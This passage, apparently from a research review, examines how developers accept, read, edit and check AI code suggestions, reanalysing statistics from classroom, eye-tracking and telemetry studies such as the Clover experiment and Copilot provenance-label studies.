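| After every keystroke | 5,193 | 453 | 8.7% |
| After a fixed delay | 1,036 | 13 | 1.3% |
| After a delay that adapted to the developer | 840 | 3 | 0.36% |

The paper's abstract reports a fall from 8.3% to 0.36%, but the first figure is a share of all suggestions and the second is a share of rejections.

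Some studies leave very fast rejections out of the acceptance rate, including *Diff Diffusion* (2026), which studies a model that predicts edits. That seems reasonable, but here, excluding the 453 blind rejections raises acceptance in the first phase only from 4.9% to 5.3%. The cut-off is also strict. A developer who types steadily at two characters per second may dismiss a suggestion after half a second without noticing it, and this would count as an ordinary rejection. The 8.7% is therefore best treated as a minimum.

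The same rule is harder to justify for acceptances, where it would count any Tab within 0.3 seconds as blind. A developer who is typing can easily dismiss a suggestion by accident because almost any key will do it, whereas accepting one takes a particular key. Accidental acceptances still happen, since Tab also indents code, but a very fast acceptance often means that the developer knew what the suggestion would be.

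For example, Copilot's 2026 model can propose several related edits at once. When the developer accepts one, the editor can show the next without waiting for the model. A developer who is renaming `fish` to `food` throughout a file can press Tab four times in two seconds without accepting blindly, because they know what each edit will be and recognize it when it appears.

The recorded time before acceptance may also leave out some of the reading. If a suggestion disappears and then returns, the developer may have read it the first time, and a log that times only the second appearance will show an almost instant acceptance. The developer may also accept a suggestion immediately in order to read it in normal colours. The code is still there to read after an acceptance, but a developer who rejects a suggestion without reading it will probably never read it.

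### How long developers take before accepting

Few published figures show how long developers take to accept a suggestion, and those figures measure different things. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 7 seconds between the display of a suggestion and its acceptance. This was measured in an extension that shows two completions, one above the other, and lets the developer accept the upper one with Tab or the lower one with Shift+Tab. Over three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 such choices in their own projects.

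Chi and colleagues conclude that users did not accept everything immediately and considered both completions. The first claim follows from the median of 7 seconds per choice. The second is plausible, but a developer could also spend 7 seconds reading only the upper completion or the surrounding code, and half of the choices took less time. Developers probably decide faster with an ordinary completion tool, because they are judging one piece of code rather than comparing two.

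In the classroom study by Hutchison and colleagues, average decision times also varied widely between students, from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds, with an overall average of 12.2 seconds. These times include ignored suggestions, so they can't show whether students took longer over the ones they accepted.

Some logging rules also cut off the longest decision times. The system in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* recorded a suggestion as rejected after 30 seconds of inactivity. A student who averages 39.1 seconds per suggestion must spend more than 30 seconds on at least some of them. If the student sits still and reads for 35 seconds, the system records a rejection, which can make careful reading look like a lack of interest.

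### From retention to review

Code that stays in the file may have stayed because somebody read it and approved it, or because nobody ever looked at it. Suppose that Ana and Ben each receive the line `return sum(values) / len(values)`, and that both of their editors record this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The suggestion appears |
| 10:00:02 | The developer presses Tab |
| 10:01:30 | The developer runs the program, which finishes without an error |
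| 10:10:02 | The accepted line is unchanged |

Ana accepts the line to see it in normal colours and then studies it for 20 seconds. She notices that it would crash on an empty list, checks the calling function further up the screen, and sees that the list always contains something. Ben presses Tab as soon as the grey text appears, because the last few suggestions were fine, and spends the next minute and a half reading the task description. Only Ana could explain what the line does and why it is safe, but both suggestions count as accepted and as unchanged at every point in the funnel.

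Averaging over many suggestions doesn't solve this. Imagine that three developers each receive the same 100 suggestions, of which 10 are wrong and the rest are what they need:

| Habit | Accepted | Unchanged later | Retention | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads first and accepts only correct code | 90 | 90 | 100% | 0 |
| Accepts everything, then reads it and corrects the errors | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0 |
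| Accepts everything and never reads it | 100 | 100 | 100% | 10 |

The developer who never reads the suggestions has the same retention as one careful developer and higher retention than the other. The difference in acceptance rates can be attributed to the developers only because all three received the same suggestions. In real logs, an acceptance rate of 90% instead of 100% could just as well come from a worse model.

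In Davalos and Zhang's data from people writing essays and stories with an AI system, 93% of the AI's text, measured in characters, remained in the final version. That would count as overreliance under some definitions. But the suggestions were short and the writers had chosen them, so Davalos and Zhang accept that many may have been sensible choices. The writers also paused for a median of 2.8 seconds right after accepting a suggestion, about 19 times their usual interval between keystrokes. Some may have been reading what they had just accepted, which a retention figure would not show.

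An edit is better evidence of reading than the absence of one, because a developer who changes a line has usually looked at it. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) traced 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers. Developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. For most of the others, either almost all of the code remained or hardly any did. Liang and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits and found that 56% of the recorded versions changed what the code did, which is difficult without understanding at least part of it. Deletion, the first edit in 21% of cases, is more ambiguous, because the developer may have found a mistake in the completion or may have changed plans without reading it.

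## Whether slower decisions catch more wrong suggestions

Researchers can't tell from acceptance and retention records who read a suggestion, but they can at least plant errors to see who misses them. Hutchison and colleagues did this in a classroom and timed each decision. Students who took longer accepted slightly fewer of the wrong suggestions, but they also accepted fewer suggestions overall, which could explain the whole difference.

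### The Clover experiment

The participants were Temple University students in the second course of an introductory Java programming sequence. Their instructor normally prohibits generative AI but made an exception for one lab session. After a 15-minute introduction to Clover with a warm-up exercise, the students had 60 minutes for the rainfall problem, a standard exercise that usually asks for the average of a series of rainfall readings. Clover used Google's Gemini 3 model to suggest a single line whenever a student paused while typing. Occasionally it showed an attention check instead, such as the incorrect line `count--`. The researchers didn't tell the students about the checks in advance because a warning would have made them more watchful.

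The analysis covers 55 students. Hutchison and colleagues left out a 56th, whose average decision time was three standard deviations from the mean. The table shows how often students produced each of Clover's five outcomes:

| Outcome | Average per student | Students who did this at least once | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed Tab and made no immediate edit | 17.1 | 45 | Accepted |
| Typed the suggestion out by hand ("slow accept") | 1.3 | 34 | Accepted |
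| Pressed Tab and edited the line at once | 17.7 | 49 | Rejected |
| Pressed Tab and deleted the line at once | 0.6 | 19 | Rejected |
| Ignored the suggestion | 36.3 | 55 | Rejected |

The main measures follow from these counts:

- acceptance rate = (Tab acceptances + slow accepts) ÷ suggestions shown
- failed-check rate = attention checks accepted ÷ attention checks shown
- average decision time = sum of all decision times ÷ suggestions shown

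The averages add up to about 73 suggestions per student, and students accepted about 25% of them by this definition. If every Tab press counted as an acceptance, the figure would be about 50%.

The definitions also affect who fails a check. A student who presses Tab on `count--` and immediately changes it to `count++` passes, which seems right, since the student noticed the error. But a student who types out `count--` and then makes the same correction apparently fails, because Clover counts a slow accept as an acceptance even if the student changes the line afterwards. Students immediately modified 53 of the 71 suggestions they typed out.

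Slow accepts, where a student types out a suggestion, are hard to interpret. Typing may be a way of checking the suggestion piece by piece, and students who did it more often tended to fail fewer checks. However, a student who never looked at the grey text and was going to write the same line anyway produces the same record.

### What the correlations show

Hutchison and colleagues averaged each measure over each student's session and compared the averages using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if students rank in the same order on two measures, −1 if they rank in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

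| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Tab acceptance rate and failed checks | 0.73 |
| Decision time and failed checks | −0.26 |
| Decision time and Tab acceptance rate | −0.47 |
| Decision time and number of program runs | −0.47 |
| Decision time and task score | −0.17 |
| Failed checks and task score | −0.17 |
| Number of program runs and task score | 0.26 |

The correlation of −0.26 is the most direct evidence that slower decisions catch more errors, and it is weak. With 55 students, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.27 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.49 to 0.01, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

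The students who took longer also scored slightly worse on the task, although a correlation of −0.17 could easily be due to chance. In their discussion, Hutchison and colleagues write that longer decision times went with "slightly improved task performance", which contradicts their own coefficient. They also suggest that looking more carefully at suggestions tends to improve performance, but these data don't support that.

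The task score is a blunt measure. The average was 10.4 out of 26 tests, and 22 students passed all 26. Those 22 alone bring the average for all 55 students to 10.4 (22 × 26 ÷ 55), so the other 33 can have passed at most two tests between them. Some of their programs didn't compile, and a nearly finished program with a missing bracket gets the same score as an empty file. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether students left wrong suggestions in their code.

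Students who took longer to decide also ran their programs less often. The researchers suggest this may be because some students accepted suggestions quickly and then ran the program to check them. But running the program is one of the actions that end a decision time, so students who run it often will tend to have shorter decision times, however carefully they read the suggestions.

### Accepting less or judging better

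The 0.73 correlation between Tab acceptance and failed checks is partly a result of how the two were measured. A student who accepts every suggestion with Tab and moves on must fail every check, while a student who never presses Tab can fail only by typing out a wrong line. Ten of the 55 students either never accepted a suggestion with Tab or immediately edited or deleted every one they accepted. Even if all students were equally good at recognising errors, those who accepted more suggestions would tend to fail more checks.

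Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general tendency to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from an AI system. In the case of code suggestions, H is the share of correct suggestions that a developer accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses to study when language models act, are:

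- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84, and z(10%) is about −1.28. A sensitivity of 0 means the developer accepts wrong suggestions as readily as correct ones. A negative criterion means the developer leans towards accepting suggestions, and a positive one towards rejecting them.

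Suppose that four students see the same mixture of correct and wrong suggestions:

| Student | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |
| Noah | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| Olga | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Paul | 95% | 32% | 2.1 | −0.59 |

Mia's sensitivity is 0.84 − 0.84 = 0, and Noah's is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Both accept 80% of the correct suggestions, but only Noah can tell them from wrong ones. Olga is no better than Mia at recognising errors, but she fails far fewer checks because she accepts less. Paul recognises errors as well as Noah does but fails slightly more checks than Olga, so a ranking by failed checks alone would put Olga ahead of him.

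The same problem affects the result for decision time. Slower students accepted fewer suggestions with Tab, so they would have failed fewer checks even if the extra time didn't help them recognise errors. A partial correlation gives a rough idea of how decision time and failed checks would be related among students with the same Tab acceptance rate:

(−0.26 + 0.47 × 0.73) ÷ √((1 − 0.47²) × (1 − 0.73²)) ≈ 0.14

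After adjustment for the Tab acceptance rate, the relationship changes sign and is too small to distinguish from zero. This adjustment may overcorrect, since the rate includes the failed checks and some students may accept fewer suggestions because they read more carefully. Still, the published correlations provide no evidence that slower students were better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones.

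Clover's logs should allow an estimate of sensitivity, since they mark which suggestions were attention checks. The acceptance rate for all other suggestions could stand in for H, although Gemini 3 probably got some of those wrong too. Students also ignore correct suggestions when they already know what they want to type, which lowers H without reflecting poor judgment.

It is also a problem that z is infinite at 0% and 100%, because a student who sees only a few checks can easily accept none or all of them. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number seen, so that 0 out of 4 becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. Estimates for individual students would still be very noisy, so comparing groups would make more sense.

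Outside programming, people are often poor at telling correct AI advice from wrong advice. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfake videos. People switched to the AI's advice in 34% of cases when it correctly contradicted their own judgment, and in about 20% of cases when they had been right and the advice was wrong. These rates give a sensitivity of only about 0.4. Developers, however, often haven't decided what to write before they read a suggestion, and they can check it against the rest of the program.

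To find out whether time itself helps, researchers would have to vary it, for instance by disabling the Tab key for two seconds after randomly chosen suggestions appear. If the wait helps students recognise errors, their sensitivity should rise. If it only makes them less willing to accept suggestions in general, their criterion should rise and their sensitivity should stay about the same.

### What the 12.2 seconds include

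The average decision time of 12.2 seconds includes everything a student did before acting, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 0.9-second looks that Alakmeh and colleagues recorded. Clover's design probably makes the difference between the two times larger.

Clover shows a suggestion when the student pauses, and people often pause to think about what to do next. Students also ignored about half of the suggestions, and the clock for an ignored suggestion runs until the student does something else. If a student left 36 ignored suggestions on screen for 20 seconds each and dealt with 37 others in 4.5 seconds each, the average would be about 12 seconds.

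Very short decision times, such as those in the blind rejections that Al Awad and colleagues counted, leave no time for careful reading. The number of wrong suggestions that students accepted in under a second would therefore be a more useful measure of how closely they inspected suggestions than their average decision time.

### Why a longer first reading might help

The expectation that slower reading catches more errors comes partly from older eye-tracking research on code review. *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which five graduate students reviewed six C programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program contained one logical error, such as a loop that ran while `i < n` instead of `i <= n`. The students knew there was exactly one error and had up to five minutes to find and explain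 it. The researchers discarded three recordings with poor data, which left 27 reviews.

The reviewers tended to read through the whole program briefly before concentrating on particular parts, looking at 72.8% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time. Uwano and colleagues call this first pass a scan and measure it as the time until the reviewer has looked at 80% of the non-blank lines. When the scan took less than 0.8 times the average, reviewers took up to 2.5 times as long as average to find the error, but with longer scans they found it faster than average.

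The proposed explanation is that a reviewer who scans the whole program first notices several suspicious places, whereas one who starts on the details too soon can get stuck on lines that are fine. The scan is normally part of the total time, so longer scans should go with longer reviews. The opposite happened, which makes the result more interesting, but 27 reviews by five people are not much evidence. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) describes a replication by Sharif, Falcone and Maletic (2012), which also found that reviewers who scanned for longer found the error sooner.

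Sharif and colleagues also found that experts performed better than novices and had shorter scan times. A longer scan may therefore help a given reader even though experts scan quickly. Something similar could explain why the slower students in the Clover study didn't get better scores. Weaker programmers may need more time for each decision and still benefit from taking it.

These experiments measured how quickly people found an error they knew was there. A student who receives `count--` while writing a program hasn't been told of an error and isn't looking for one. A one-line suggestion also has little to scan. The equivalent of scanning would be reading the surrounding program to see what `count` is for. Neither the time spent looking at the suggestion nor the time taken to decide measures that reading separately.

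Developers may also read code less closely when it looks familiar, and language models usually write familiar-looking code even when it is wrong. One reviewer in Uwano and colleagues' experiment assumed that an input step was correct because "it is written in a typical way".

More recent studies show that people can spend longer on code without any clear benefit. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), reviewers spent more time looking at the code in proposed changes labelled as high priority, but the researchers found no noticeable difference in performance. Khojah and colleagues found that 32 practitioners looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated. The researchers planted faults in the code but didn't score whether participants found them, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped.

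Where reviewers spend their time may matter more than how much time they spend. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which longer fixations on the faulty code were associated with finding more bugs. Looking at the right lines probably helps people find errors, but reviewers also keep looking at code after they notice something odd, so some of the extra looking may come after the discovery.

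## Where developers look when judging generated code

Developers tend to look at code for longer when they know it came from an AI system, and they may look in different places. However, students who programmed with Copilot spent less time looking at each piece of code than when they programmed with another person. The studies compared different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

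### Repairing Copilot's mistakes

Tang and colleagues recorded 28 people, most of them students, as they repaired faulty Copilot code in three Java projects: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. The researchers had chosen requests for which Copilot made typical errors, 12 in all, such as giving a lion feathers in the zoo project. Everybody started from the same files, had 20 minutes per project and could use Copilot for the repairs. Twenty had never used it before.

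The researchers told 14 participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other 14 nothing about its origin. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the uninformed participants said they hadn't realised the code was AI-generated, even though they had Copilot in their own editor throughout. The code's style probably offered few clues, since 11 of the 28 participants praised its style and readability.

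Looking back and forth between the code and the comments was one of the two most common sequences of behaviour in the recordings. Copilot had generated the code from these comments, so participants could compare each request with the result. One participant described having to match the code to the prompt.

Tang and colleagues present this switching as specific to generated code, but nobody in their study repaired human-written code for comparison. People may switch just as often whenever a comment states what the code below it should do. Because a comment sits right next to its code, a small vertical tracking error can also register as a switch.

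Tang, Chen and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing AI-Generated Code*, describe an earlier round with nine people and the same three projects. These participants accepted most of Copilot's suggestions during the repairs, then closely examined both the prompt and the code.

### What knowing the origin changed

The table shows the main differences between the two groups of 14. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if knowing the origin had no effect.

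| Measure | Informed | Not informed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Total fixation time per project | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Average length of a fixation | 0.49 s | 0.44 s | 0.090 |
| Time reading the instructions | 49 s | 67 s | 0.029 |
| Searches and jumps to related code | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |
| Uses of the clipboard | 7.8 | 11.3 | 0.017 |
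| Self-reported effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |

The informed participants repaired about 6.9 of the 12 bugs on average, and the others about 5.4. The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

The informed participants' total fixation time was 23% longer than that of the others. The difference for the code itself may be larger, because the informed participants spent less time on the instructions. If the totals include time spent reading the instructions, as the description of the method suggests, the informed participants looked at code and comments for about 206 seconds per project and the others for about 139.

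Participants who were told that Copilot had written the code used Copilot nearly twice as often as those who weren't told. Being told may have led to better repairs by making them look more carefully, or simply by reminding them that they could ask Copilot for help. The study can't separate these explanations because participants could choose how to make each repair.

### How firm the differences are

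The published averages suggest that many of the tests used projects, instead of people, as data points. The informed group's average effort of 6.394 equals 211 ÷ 33, and the other group's 5.595 equals 207 ÷ 37. The average numbers of searches, Copilot uses and clipboard uses are also consistent with dividing by 33 and 37. Fourteen people with three projects each would give 42 records per group, so 9 records seem to be missing from the informed group and 5 from the other.

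Tang and colleagues compared the groups with Student's t-test, which assumes that all records are independent. Records of two projects by the same person are not, because someone who reads slowly in one project will probably read slowly in the next. If such pairs had a correlation of 0.5, the p-value for fixation time would rise from 0.050 to about 0.14.

The number of tests is another problem. The measures described in the paper allow 24 comparisons between the groups:

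- the repair rate
- the time spent on the instructions
- the ratio of time on code to time on comments
- eight kinds of action in the editor
- six workload ratings
- seven gaze measures

If knowing the code's origin had no effect, about two or three of the 24 tests would still have a p-value below 0.10, the threshold Tang and colleagues use for "partially significant" results. They report ten, which is more than chance would usually produce, although several of the measures overlap and the p-values are probably too low. None of the ten would remain significant after a strict correction for 24 tests, which would require a p-value of about 0.002. The groups therefore probably differed in some way, but the data are too weak to identify how with confidence.

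The repair rate is a somewhat stronger result than the gaze measures. Its p-value is consistent with a comparison of two groups of 14 people if the number of bugs each person fixed typically varied by about two, which is plausible. The repair rate also matters in itself, whereas a longer fixation time needs interpretation.

The evidence for greater "search effort" is particularly weak. It rests partly on saccade time, which was 2.3 seconds per project in the informed group and 1.7 in the other. Both figures are less than 1% of fixation time because the researchers counted only eye movements that linked two fixations within 50 milliseconds, or about three gaze samples at 60 Hz.

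One ratio that Tang and colleagues report also contradicts their conclusion that informed participants looked more at the prompts relative to the code. "Time on Code/Time on Comment" was 0.233 in the informed group and 0.179 in the other. Taken literally, this means the informed group spent more time on code relative to comments.

The simplest explanation is that the ratio is upside down. Splitting the estimates of 206 and 139 seconds both ways gives these rough figures:

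| How to read the ratio | Informed: code | Informed: comments | Not informed: code | Not informed: comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 39 s | 167 s | 21 s | 118 s |
| Upside down | 167 s | 39 s | 118 s | 21 s |

If the ratio is correct as printed, people who were repairing a program for up to 20 minutes would have looked at its code for well under a minute. The inverted ratio is much more believable, and it agrees with the paper's conclusion. With either ratio, the informed participants looked at the comments for longer in absolute terms. But the p-value for the ratio is 0.093, so even the inverted ratio is weak evidence that their attention shifted towards the prompts.

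Tang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.103 between this ratio and repair success, with a p-value of 0.066. A correlation that small needs roughly 320 records to reach that p-value, close to the 336 combinations of 28 people and 12 bugs. With 28 independent observations, one per person, the p-value would be about 0.6. The study therefore gives almost no evidence that people who paid more attention to the prompts made better repairs.

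### Labels on identical code

Khojah and colleagues tested a provenance label, which marks code as written by an AI or a person, by attaching it to code that people had written. They took Python files from two open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021, and shortened each to about 77 lines. The 32 practitioners each reviewed four files and saw labels in two of them. Different participants saw the same passages with and without a label, so differences in the code can't explain the result.

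The label was a highlighted comment that named a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI, the time of generation and the supposed prompt. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the label increased fixation time by about 39% on average, with a 95% interval from 9% to 75%. The increase depended heavily on the passage. Participants spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and 15 extra seconds on a 25-line passage, an increase of 60%. The label made hardly any difference for passages that were quick to review.

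Developers may have spent part of the extra time reading the label. The paper doesn't state whether looks at the label text count towards the passage, and a 15-word prompt takes three to five seconds to read. That could account for all of the extra time on the six-line passage, but not easily for the extra 15 seconds on the longer one. If everyone read the label, the short passages should also have shown an increase.

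The prompt also gave participants something to check the code against, and fourteen reported using it. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between prompt and code, much like the participants in the repair study. Others read it first, as documentation, then read the code. A label that said only "AI-generated" might therefore have a smaller effect.

Participants' accounts only partly matched the gaze data. Twenty of the 32 said they reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way, though even they tended to pay some extra attention to the labelled passages. Others said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but the average length of their saccades barely changed. Khojah and colleagues interpret short saccades as a sign of line-by-line reading, and conclude that participants spent more time without reading more thoroughly.

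Twelve participants said they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. The researchers found no gaze pattern that reliably distinguished these 12 from the rest, but two people can look at the same line for the same time while checking for different things.

Labels saying who wrote the code affected reviewers' gaze before large language models became common programming tools. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, asked ten students to review six bug fixes in a Java charting library. Two of the fixes came from an automated repair tool and four from people. Regardless of who or what wrote them, the researchers randomly labeled three as the work of a tool called jGenProg and three as the work of a human developer.

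| Average per review | Machine label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 348 s | 350 s |
| Number of fixations | 353 | 339 |
| Average length of a fixation | 254 ms | 232 ms |
| Share of fixes accepted | 60% | 52% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study could have missed fairly large effects. Reviews varied so much that, with about 30 per label, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly a third or more in the number of fixations. It could easily have missed a 23% increase, like the one in fixation time in the repair study.

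Bertram and colleagues found that the students spent more time looking at the class and methods a fix changed when it was labelled as human-written, and more time looking at the unit tests when it was labelled as machine-generated. Unit tests are small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. The students rated machine-labelled fixes as less readable, so they may have preferred to judge them by their tests. That would be sensible if the tests are good, but automated repair tools can produce fixes that pass the available tests without solving the underlying problem.

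The published statistics leave some doubt about this shift. Bertram and colleagues report F(1,5) = 2.149 with a p-value below 0.05, but those values give a p-value of about 0.20. The degrees of freedom may be a misprint. A separate test on the changed class and methods also gave a p-value below 0.05, but the study had ten participants, so the shift needs replication.

*An Eye for Trust* reports similar shifts in a study of 37 students, again with six bug fixes from the charting library. Its labels gave the priority of the fix and the seniority of its author, either a "Senior Developer" at $100 an hour or a "Developer" at $40, and had nothing to do with AI. High-priority labels drew more attention to the unit tests, and senior-author labels drew more attention to the changed methods. Total fixation time was almost the same for senior authors (257 seconds) and junior authors (252 seconds).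 The paper reports its tests for these shifts with the same doubtful degrees of freedom.

If the shifts are real, they suggest that reviewers use any information about a change to decide where to look first. An AI label would then be one cue among several, and its effect on where they look needn't reflect a particular attitude to AI.

### Programming with Copilot or with a person

In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) compared an AI assistant with a human partner. Twenty-one students worked on a text version of Minesweeper in Python. In random order, they spent 20 minutes with Copilot, 10 minutes typing while a human partner watched and commented, and 10 minutes watching and commenting while the partner typed. An eye tracker took 1000 samples per second, and 15 recordings were good enough to analyse.

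| Average | With Copilot | Typing, with a partner | Watching a partner type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per token | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 |
| Looking time per token | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms |
| Length of the first fixation on a token | 273 ms | 284 ms | 279 ms |
| Lines of code, adjusted for session length | 19 | 11 | 15 |

Looking time per token was 12% to 16% lower with Copilot. Al Madi suggests this may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output without checking it. He also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

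Easier code probably isn't the reason. Five programmers rated the readability of 20 samples of the code without knowing where the samples came from, and the Copilot samples scored no better than the others. The code from the Copilot sessions even scored higher on a standard measure of difficulty.

However, the measurements cover all the code in the Copilot sessions, including lines that students typed themselves. A lower average could mean that students skimmed Copilot's lines, or that they no longer had to watch each word as they typed it. In the other two sessions, a partner could also draw the student's eyes to the code by pointing at a line or asking about it. The result therefore doesn't show how closely students inspected Copilot's code.

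The students also produced more code with Copilot, so they had more tokens to look at. Multiplying the adjusted number of lines by the looking time per token gives a rough index of their total looking time:

- with Copilot: 19 × 585 ≈ 11,100
- typing, with a partner: 11 × 696 ≈ 7,700
- watching a partner type: 15 × 664 ≈ 10,000

By this estimate, students spent more total time looking at code when they used Copilot, even though they gave each token less attention. The estimate assumes that lines had about the same number of tokens in all sessions.

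The p-values below 0.001 for the three gaze measures also call for some caution, because the test probably treated thousands of tokens as independent observations. An 11-millisecond difference in the first fixation would otherwise be very hard to detect with 15 people. The differences in looking time per token are larger and may well be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than such low p-values would normally mean.

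According to a caption in *An Eye for Trust*, participants put more visual effort into evaluating outputs and errors when they had help from Copilot than when they had help from a peer, which appears to contradict Al Madi. One paragraph on the method also describes 37 people fixing two bugs with help from Copilot or a peer. But the rest of the paper describes the experiment on priority and seniority, which had no Copilot condition, and gives no numbers for the caption's claim.

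The caption may have come from another project. *AI or Ally?* (Salib and Sharafi, 2026) uses eye tracking to study how students rely on Copilot and on human peers, and Sharafi also co-wrote *An Eye for Trust*. Without data, the caption can't be used as evidence that people look harder at outputs and errors when working with an AI assistant.

### Why the results differ

The studies that measured looking time differ in almost every respect:

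| Study | What varied | Task | Where looks counted | Looking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Madi | Copilot or a human partner | Write a game | Each token of the program | 12–16% lower with Copilot |
| Tang and colleagues | Knowing the origin or not | Repair faulty code | All text in the project | 23% higher when informed |
| Khojah and colleagues | AI label or no label | Review files | The labelled passage | Up to 60% higher with a label |

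Only Al Madi compared working with an AI to working with a person. In the other two studies, everyone read the same code and only the information they had about it differed. Developers could look less closely at code they write with an AI, but more closely at code they are told an AI wrote.

The choice of region to measure could alone reverse a result, as the estimate for the Minesweeper sessions shows. If an assistant doubles the amount of code and total looking time rises by half, a study will find more attention to code if it measures the whole session, but 25% less if it measures each token. Looking time per line of generated code is usually a more informative measure of how closely developers inspect the code, because each line can contain an error.

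The task probably matters a lot too. The Minesweeper students were trying to build something quickly. Nobody had asked them to find faults, and they could leave errors until the program misbehaved. Reviewers and people repairing faulty code have to look for problems, which takes extra reading. None of these studies varied the instructions, though, so this explanation is a plausible guess. The task also can't explain the difference between informed and uninformed participants in the repair study, since both groups had the same one.

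Knowing that AI wrote the code can't by itself make people look longer, because the students in the Copilot sessions knew they were using Copilot. This knowledge may matter mainly when people are already looking for faults, because they then know what kind to expect. One participant in the labelling study said that odd complexity in a colleague's code probably has a reason, whereas in AI-written code it immediately seems strange. Reviewers who think this way would likely look longer at complicated passages and read simple ones as usual, which fits what Khojah and colleagues found.

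Differences between the participants are a less convincing explanation. The repair study relied mostly on students and the labelling study on practitioners averaging seven years in industry, yet both found longer looking times. The Minesweeper participants were also students, but their sessions showed the opposite result.

Both the 2022 and the 2024 results describe early versions of Copilot. Sample records in the paper by Tang and colleagues are dated September and November 2022, and some of the errors were so crude that participants called them "ridiculous". Current tools probably make fewer such errors, so reviewers gain less from skimming for them. Developers who now receive generated code every day would also be more likely to suspect that an AI wrote it than people who had mostly never used Copilot.

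More recent studies suggest that a label can change how people look at code without changing their judgment of it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, the labelling study, used labels dated September 2025 and still found longer looking times. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants rated four pieces of code randomly labelled with the author's rank and use of AI, and only the author's rank biased the ratings. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI-written changes, describes the evidence that labels alone affect review outcomes as mixed and dependent on the task.

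## Checking by running, rereading and editing

Developers check generated code by reading it, but they also run it, return to it later, change it or throw it away. They often do so after accepting it, when most measurements of inline suggestions have stopped. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured how much time these activities take by having 21 programmers label recordings of their own work.

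### Twelve activities in a coding session

The programmers worked at a large company as engineers, researchers or interns, and 11 of them had never used Copilot. Each had up to 20 minutes for a small task, such as finding and plotting the two most strongly correlated features in a dataset. Nineteen worked in Python. Copilot showed them 1,024 suggestions in total, and they accepted 34.0%.

Right after the task, each participant watched the screen recording in a labelling tool. The tool had cut the recording at every event in Copilot's log, such as a suggestion appearing or the participant accepting it. Participants labelled each piece with one of 12 activity states. An average session lasted about 12 minutes and produced 149 labels, or about one every five seconds.

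Two of the states concern the timing of checks. In "Thinking/Verifying Suggestion", the programmer is actively considering a suggestion, which may still be grey or may already be in the file. In "Deferring Thought For Later", the programmer accepts a suggestion without completely verifying it, but plans to do so afterwards. The version that Mozannar and colleagues published in 2024 gives the average share of session time for every state:

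| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Thinking about or verifying a suggestion | 22.4% |
| Writing new code | 14.1% |
| Editing the last accepted suggestion | 11.9% |
| Writing prompts for Copilot | 11.6% |
| Running, debugging or testing code | 11.3% |
| Thinking about new code to write | 10.9% |
| Looking up documentation | 7.5% |
| Editing self-written code | 4.3% |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 4.2% |
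| Deferring thought for later | 1.4% |
| Writing documentation | 0.5% |
| Not thinking | 0.01% |

The 22.4% is about 2 minutes and 45 seconds per session, or 3.4 seconds per suggestion shown. That is nearly four times the average look Alakmeh and colleagues recorded, but the label also covers thinking and any rereading after acceptance. The figure could also be too low, because each segment of the recording got only one label. Programmers who checked a suggestion for one second and then typed for four were supposed to label all five seconds as writing.

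The 22.4% for verifying doesn't include all checking, because running code has its own label. Adding the time spent running, debugging and testing code, and editing accepted suggestions, brings the total to 45.6%. That is probably too high, since some of the debugging must have been of code participants wrote themselves. Participants also differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for verifying alone.

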